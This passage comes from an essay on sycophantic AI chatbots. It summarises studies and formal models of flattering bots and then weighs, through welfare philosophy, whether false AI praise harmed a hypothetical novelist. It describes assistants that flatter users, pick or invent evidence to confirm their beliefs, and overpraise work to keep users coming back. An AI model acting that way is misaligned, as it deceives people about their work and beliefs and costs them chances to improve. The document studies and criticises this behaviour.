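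A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, so flattery had some effect, but even this version did not widen the gap compared with deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think that useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery. The model allows for very little of this because its bot reports only one item per round. If a truthful bot had to report both items, it could not leave anything out, and flattery would have no effect. Real replies often include several points, some of them unwelcome.

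This is good evidence that a flattering chatbot does not necessarily push people further towards what they already think. It is weaker evidence about manuscripts, because the participants had only just seen each problem, whereas a writer may have spent a year on a manuscript. Their conversations were also short, while the model's worst results build up over many rounds.

### A yes-or-no question and endless new evidence

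The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* names the model's distance from real conditions as its biggest weakness, including the reduction of complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question. These simplifications leave out much of the value of feedback to a writer. A manuscript can have a strong plot and weak dialogue, and the writer can revise the dialogue. In the model, the manuscript never changes, so criticism can lower her opinion of it but can't help her improve it.

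The model also gives the bot two new pieces of evidence every round. This suits a question about vaccines, which has fresh news every day, better than it suits a manuscript. An assistant that has read the same 300 pages forty times has little new to report, so its repeated praise, like the reassurances Brooks got, adds almost no evidence. The simulations may therefore exaggerate how much such praise should sway a careful writer. But the beliefs of a writer who counts each repetition as new evidence could still change in the same way as the unsuspecting user's.

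### One independent reader

The simulated user hears only from the bot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) keeps this assumption in another purely theoretical model, but its bot can find evidence on the internet and show the user its sources. The model represents a belief as a ball on a surface with two valleys, one for the truth and one for the delusion. Flattery deepens the valleys, so it takes stronger evidence to move the ball from one to the other. Strong, authentic evidence can move it, but facts the chatbot has picked to suit the user make this harder because they deepen the valley the ball is already in.

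Ghosh and colleagues also suggest testing for flattery by starting several separate conversations from a position of uncertainty, each with a slight leaning one way or the other. If the bot's evidence follows the leaning each time, it may be flattering the user. A writer could do this by sounding hopeful about her manuscript in one chat and doubtful in another.

A human reader who has never seen the conversation is a better check than evidence that the chatbot has chosen. Suppose, using invented figures in the first model, that such a reader approves 80% of good manuscripts and 20% of bad ones. A rejection then divides the writer's odds that her manuscript is good by 4. If she still thinks the probability is 50%, one rejection lowers it to 20%. But if the bot has already raised her odds to 130 to 1, one rejection leaves them at about 32 to 1, or 97%. It would take four independent rejections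 to bring her below 50%, unless she also realised that the bot's praise was weaker evidence than she had thought.

She would do much better to ask the reader first. If an unsuspecting writer with a weak manuscript does this before talking to a bot that always flatters and can invent evidence, her chance of becoming 99% sure that the manuscript is good falls from 50% to about 21%. If the reader rejects it, the chance is about 1%, because she then tells the bot in four rounds out of five that the manuscript isn't good enough, and the bot agrees. Nearly all of the 21% comes from the one weak manuscript in five that the reader wrongly approves.

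The bot in this example still strengthens whatever opinion the writer brings to it, so it is no more honest than before. If the reader wrongly rejects a good manuscript, the bot will probably help convince the writer that it is bad.

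## A novelist who never learns that the praise was false

Undeserved praise usually does harm through its consequences. A writer sends out a weak manuscript and gets a rejection, or someone like Allan Brooks finds out the truth and feels ashamed. Philosophers have asked whether the praise still does harm when such consequences never come.

Suppose a novelist called Helen writes eight books in the second half of her life. She shows every chapter to an AI assistant, which tells her that her prose is luminous and her characters are unforgettable. Any experienced editor would see that the books are mediocre, but no editor ever tells her. She publishes them herself, sells a few copies, and assumes that serious readers have yet to discover her. She has enough money, a happy marriage and good friends. She dies content at 80, believing that she has written fine novels. Was she worse off than she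 thought, and if so, was it because of the praise?

### Harms that nobody feels

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, objects to the common saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If it were true, a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as they stayed polite to his face. Nor would a famous author if, after his death, everyone came to believe that his brother had written his books.

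Nagel also asks why it hurts to discover a betrayal. The natural explanation is that betrayal is bad. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it hurts, it would be hard to see why the pain was reasonable. Similarly, if Helen had learned the truth about her novels, she would have been upset about something that was already wrong.

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like. A person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain could, for example, have the experience of writing a great novel and believe it was really happening. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if we were. In 1989 he added an example much closer to Helen's. He suggested that we would not want our children to take lifelong pride in their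 art while critics and friends only pretended to admire it, even if the children never found out.

In *Deceived Businessman*, Weijers (2017) describes a third example, from Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998). Two businessmen die believing that they had loving families, successful companies and the respect of their communities. One was right, but the other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner was stealing from the company. The two lives felt exactly the same, but most people would much rather have the first man's.

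Helen's case is milder than any of these. She really wrote her books, her husband really loves her, and nobody laughs at her in private. So someone could think that the businessman was badly off and Helen was fine.

### The hedonist's answer

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain or displeasure is bad. On this view, if Helen's life felt as good as a great novelist's, she was just as well off. The best argument for this is that whatever is good or bad for someone should make some difference to them. Whether Helen's books are good matters to readers and critics, but it didn't affect how any of her days went.

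Hedonists can also explain why many people disagree. People usually discover deception eventually, so we have good reason to dread it, and we may still dread it when we imagine a case in which no one ever discovers it. Hedonists can add that people can wrong us without harming us. A neighbour who secretly reads Helen's diary and puts it back wrongs her, even if she is no worse off.

But hedonists can accept that people are sometimes harmed without noticing. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, distinguishes two principles that philosophers often confuse. The narrow one is that an event can be bad for someone only if they experience it as bad. The wide one is that it can be bad for them only if it makes some difference to their experience. Suppose that an honest opinion would have led Helen to give up novels for garden design, which she would have enjoyed even more. Then the praise left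 her less happy than she would have been, and a hedonist should say that it harmed her, even though she never noticed.

### Surveys about the experience machine

If most people refuse Nozick's machine because they care about reality, hedonism looks wrong. But they may have other reasons. They may worry that the machine will break down, feel unable to abandon their families, or prefer to leave things as they are, which psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, describes a test for this bias in which participants imagine learning that they already live in a machine and can choose to unplug.

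*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports the results of De Brigard's original study. 87% of participants preferred to stay in the machine when real life meant a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco. If contact with reality were as important as Nozick thought, more people should have left for Monaco. However, the machine was the status quo, so a bias towards leaving things alone would favour staying. The groups were also small, with only 24 people considering the prison.

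In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove bias in either direction. He asked first-year students about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had to choose one for good. About 55% thought the machine would be best for Boris, whereas 16% of those who read Nozick's version would plug themselves in.

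Boris's machine life was much more enjoyable than his real one, though. Someone could value reality and still think this much extra pleasure was worth more. So Rowland repeated the survey with 81 people and made the two lives equally enjoyable. This time 73 chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. A convinced hedonist should have found the two lives equally good. The survey had no box for that answer, but only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

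Together, the surveys suggest that most people think contact with reality is worth something, and that many would trade it for a large gain in pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses the objection that trained philosophers judge such cases better than the public. This is a weak defence of Nozick, because philosophers have often read his conclusion in a textbook before they test their own reactions.

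Status quo bias can't easily explain why people pity the businessman or Helen, because nobody in these examples has to leave one life for another, and we are comparing lives that are already over. A more likely distortion is that we know the truth about Helen's novels and find it hard to think about her without imagining how she would feel if she knew it too.

### What Helen wanted

Many philosophers think that a life goes well when people get what they want. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) describes very different versions of this view. On Preference-Hedonism, only our preferences about our own experiences count, so if Helen wants to write well, it is enough that she believes she does. On the Success Theory, all her preferences about her own life count, so she has to actually write well, whether or not she ever finds out if she does.

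Parfit limits the Success Theory to desires about a person's own life because it would otherwise be absurd. If he meets a sick stranger and hopes that the stranger recovers, and this happens years later without his knowledge, his life has not gone better. But suppose that he tries to be a good parent and then goes into exile. If his children later fail because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, the theory implies that his own life has gone worse, even though he never hears about it. Like the wish to be a good parent, Helen's wish to write fine novels is about what she does with her life, so the theory implies that her failure was bad for her.

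The Success Theory fits the common reaction to Helen well, and it makes what matters in her life depend on what she wants. If she had written only to pass the time, the quality of the books would make no difference to how well her life went. There is some doubt, however, about whether an unmet wish is bad in itself, as pain is, or just means that she missed something good. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, credits Kagan with noticing that philosophers tend to neglect the question of what makes a life go badly.

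The philosopher Wayne Sumner took a position between hedonism and the Success Theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He held that well-being is happiness, but only if the happiness is authentic, which means, among other things, that it must be informed. Hawkins explains in *Well-Being* (2015) that people can meet this condition without knowing all the facts, as long as learning them would not undermine their happiness.

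So whether Helen's happiness counts as well-being in Sumner's sense depends on why she was happy. If she mostly loved the quiet mornings at her desk, her happiness would probably have survived an honest review. If she was happy because she expected people to read her in a hundred years, it would not have survived, so it doesn't count. This distinction seems sensible, but it oddly implies that a thick-skinned novelist could be better off than a sensitive one even if both wrote equally bad books, had equally happy lives and believed the same false praise.

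### Achievement and self-knowledge

On other theories, some things are good or bad for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples of possible goods include knowledge and developing one's abilities. His examples of possible evils include being deceived and taking aesthetic pleasure in what is ugly. If such pleasure is bad for us, Helen was a little worse off each time she enjoyed rereading one of her clumsy sentences.

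Achievement is another candidate. In "Welfare and the Achievement of Goals" (2004), Simon Keller argued that achieving any goal, however silly, makes a person's life better in one respect. Helen achieved her goal of finishing eight novels but failed in her goal of writing good ones. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a result, and she attributes much of its value to the effort and skill it takes. Finishing eight mediocre novels could therefore be an achievement. But if the assistant's praise persuaded Helen that her first drafts were finished, she skipped revising them, which is the hardest part of the work, and her achievement was smaller than it could have been.

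Hawkins finds it plausible, though she doesn't fully commit to the idea, that it is good in itself to have a true picture of one's own life, including how one's main projects turned out. A person who develops dementia and forgets her children seems worse off, even if she doesn't realise she has forgotten them and feels no regret. Helen's loss is much smaller but similar in kind, because she was wrong about the work she had given half her life to.

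According to Hawkins, a belief that is true by luck is as good for a person as one based on solid evidence. Suppose an assistant calls every novel brilliant, and one of its users really is a brilliant novelist. Her good opinion of her work has no better basis than Helen's, but it is true, so she has lost nothing. In this respect, the assistant's praise harms only the users who don't deserve it.

### The same books without the praise

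The examples from Nozick and Kagan compare false success with real success. We can use that comparison to decide whether Helen's life went as well as she thought, but not whether the praise harmed her, because her books would have been no better if the assistant had not praised them. To judge the praise, we have to compare her life with one in which she wrote the same books and knew what they were worth.

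The table gives both comparisons. It assumes for now that honest feedback would not have changed what she wrote.

| What makes a life go well | Compared with writing fine books and knowing it | Compared with honest feedback on the same books |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | No worse | Better off, if the truth would have made her less happy |
| Getting what she wanted in her own life | Worse off | Worse off in one respect, if she wanted the truth |
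| Happiness that would survive the truth | Worse off, if hers would not | Depends on how happy she would have been knowing the truth |
| Achievement | Worse off | The same |
| True beliefs about her life | Worse off | Worse off in one respect |

On most of these theories, Helen was worse off than a good novelist. But the second comparison gives much less reason to blame the praise, because with or without it her wish to write well goes unmet and her achievement is the same. Nagel's argument needs the same care, since Helen would be upset to learn the truth mainly because the books were mediocre, which the assistant did not cause, and only partly because it had misled her.

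Helen may not have wanted the truth. Some people ask an assistant only for encouragement, and if she had done so, she would have no complaint about the false praise under the Success Theory. Hawkins suggests that a desire theorist could reply that caring about something partly consists in wanting to know how it is going. Someone who cares about her novels would then want the truth about them at some level, even if she is also afraid of it, and the praise would satisfy one of her wishes but frustrate another.

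Hawkins also considers a theory on which facts can be good or bad for us only once we know about them. On this view, Helen's failure never became bad for her, and a critic who told her the truth would have made it bad for her. That seems unfair to the critic. The theory also gives people a reason to hide bad news, which Hawkins recognises as a problem. She suggests adding that true beliefs are good in themselves, so that learning something bad is both good and bad for a person. Whether Helen should have heard the truth would then depend on how painful it was and how much it mattered.

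### What the praise took from her

If nothing else would have changed without the praise, the only loss we can blame on it is the novelist's false belief, and that may be a small loss. Most people overrate themselves somewhat, and Hawkins thinks such illusions need not make them worse off if they otherwise see their lives accurately. Ordinary illusions exaggerate something real, and they respond to feedback. A man who thinks he is hilarious, when he is only fairly funny, will think a little less of his wit when people don't laugh.

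Helen's illusion was less innocent than that of the man who overrates his jokes, because it was about her main project rather than a minor trait, and because the assistant took the place of the readers who might have corrected it. Still, she was right about her marriage, her friends and most of what she had done, so it would be an exaggeration to say she lived in a delusion. She was much closer to that man than to someone in Nozick's tank.

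In some cases the truth may not be worth having. Hawkins discusses Sumner's example of Asta, who wants to know how her son died in a war, learns the terrible details and never recovers. If the truth would have destroyed Helen at 79, a kind friend might have kept quiet. But that wouldn't justify praising her first chapter decades earlier, when she could still have acted on the truth.

The loss of what she could have done may be much larger. Nagel describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. He doesn't mind his condition, but we pity him because of the person he was and could still have been. Nagel concludes that a person's fortunes depend on their history and possibilities as well as on how they feel. If Helen had the talent to write one very good book, and candid criticism of her dialogue would have helped her write it, the praise deprived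 her of that book. Without the praise, her books would have been different, and her wish to write well might have come true.

Or she might have stopped writing and done something else. Helen was glad to be a novelist, but this doesn't prove that she made the best choice. Parfit points out that people can be glad of whichever option they take. He may be glad that he went to a party, even if he would also have been glad to stay at home and read *King Lear*. To decide which evening would be better for him, we have to compare how glad he would be in each case. Helen could have been mildly glad to be a novelist when she would have been delighted to design gardens.

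The lost chances could also be worth nothing. Perhaps she had no more talent than the books show, would have ignored all criticism, and would have enjoyed nothing else as much. The praise may have given her thousands of happy hours of writing that an honest opinion would have spoiled. Nozick allowed that a limited time in the machine might be harmless or teach people something useful. The same could be true of flattery that keeps a beginner writing, if she gets a more honest opinion before her eighth book.

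### Praise from a machine that may not mean it

Helen may also have believed that someone admired her work. Suppose her story has three versions. In the first, the praise comes from a sister who has poor taste but loves the books. In the second, it comes from a friend who finds them boring and pretends otherwise. In the third, it comes from the assistant.

Helen overrates her novels in all three cases, but only the sister was moved by them, and many novelists would be happy to have moved even one reader. The friend also insults her, because he has deceived someone who trusted him and may privately look down on her. Much of the discomfort in Nozick's example of the artist comes from critics and friends of this kind.

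The assistant may do neither. It is uncertain whether AI models have anything like opinions or feelings about what they read. If they have none, the assistant did not enjoy Helen's books, but it also did not despise her or betray her as a friend could, so her case is less bad than the second one. People at the company that made the assistant may still have wronged her, even without reading her novels, if they knew that it overpraised users' work and left it that way because users came back.

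Whether the lack of real admiration mattered depends on what Helen thought she was getting. If she used the assistant only to measure the quality of her books, it didn't need to feel anything, and its only fault was inaccuracy. But she may have thought of it as her most devoted reader. Many of the people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied felt at least as close to their chatbots. If so, she was wrong about a relationship as well as about her books, which makes her more like the businessman. Accurate praise would not have corrected her mistake about the relationship, because she could have written a masterpiece, heard from the assistant that it was one, and still have had no reader who loved it.

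Here too, removing the praise would not have given Helen real appreciation, because an honest assistant would have offered no more admiration than a flattering one. The praise deprived her of real appreciation only if it kept her from looking for human readers. A local writing group might have been lukewarm about most of her work, but one member might have loved a single chapter.

### Whether it was Helen who was worse off

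Kagan doubts that facts like these can affect how well off a person is. As Hawkins reconstructs it, his argument in *The limits of well-being* (Kagan, 1992) has three premises: an increase in well-being benefits the person, a benefit must change the person and not merely their relations to other things, and a person is no more than a mind and a body. A change in someone's well-being must therefore be a change in their mind or body.

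Imagine two Helens with identical thoughts, feelings and brains, only one of whom wrote fine novels. On Kagan's (1994) argument in *Me and My Life*, they are equally well off, because they differ only in how their beliefs relate to some books. But Kagan also argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with a person's life going well. The Helen who did not write fine novels may have been perfectly well off, even though her life went less well than the other Helen's.

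The premise about benefits is the easiest to doubt. Hawkins finds it plausible for distant events that a person never hears about. If someone secretly grants one of Helen's wishes and she never learns of it, it seems strange to say she has benefited. But the premise is less convincing for knowledge, which is a relation between a person's mind and the world. Nagel goes further and holds that some misfortunes, such as deception, consist in a person's relation to things outside them.

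Nozick's example of the children also challenges Kagan's view. Parents who hope their child's success is real surely hope so for the child's sake. Kagan could reply that they want two things for the child, to be well off and to have a good life, and that only the second requires real success. The example is consistent with both accounts of what the parents want.

King (2018) draws a related distinction in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, arguing that extra well-being during some period doesn't always make a life better as a whole. Helen's years of contentment could be an example, if the false praise made them happier without making her life better. But King thinks both well-being at a time and the goodness of a life are part of a person's own good. If he is right, distinguishing them doesn't make the goodness of her life as a whole any less Helen's concern.

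Kagan's doubt applies to the false belief and the missing appreciation, since both depend on how Helen's mind related to things outside it. It has much less force against the lost chances. If honest criticism would have made her a more skilful writer, or led her to work she enjoyed more, her own mind would have been different. A hedonist would count the lost enjoyment too. So whether the praise harmed Helen depends heavily on what she would have done if she had heard the truth in time, which neither she nor the assistant could have known for certain.
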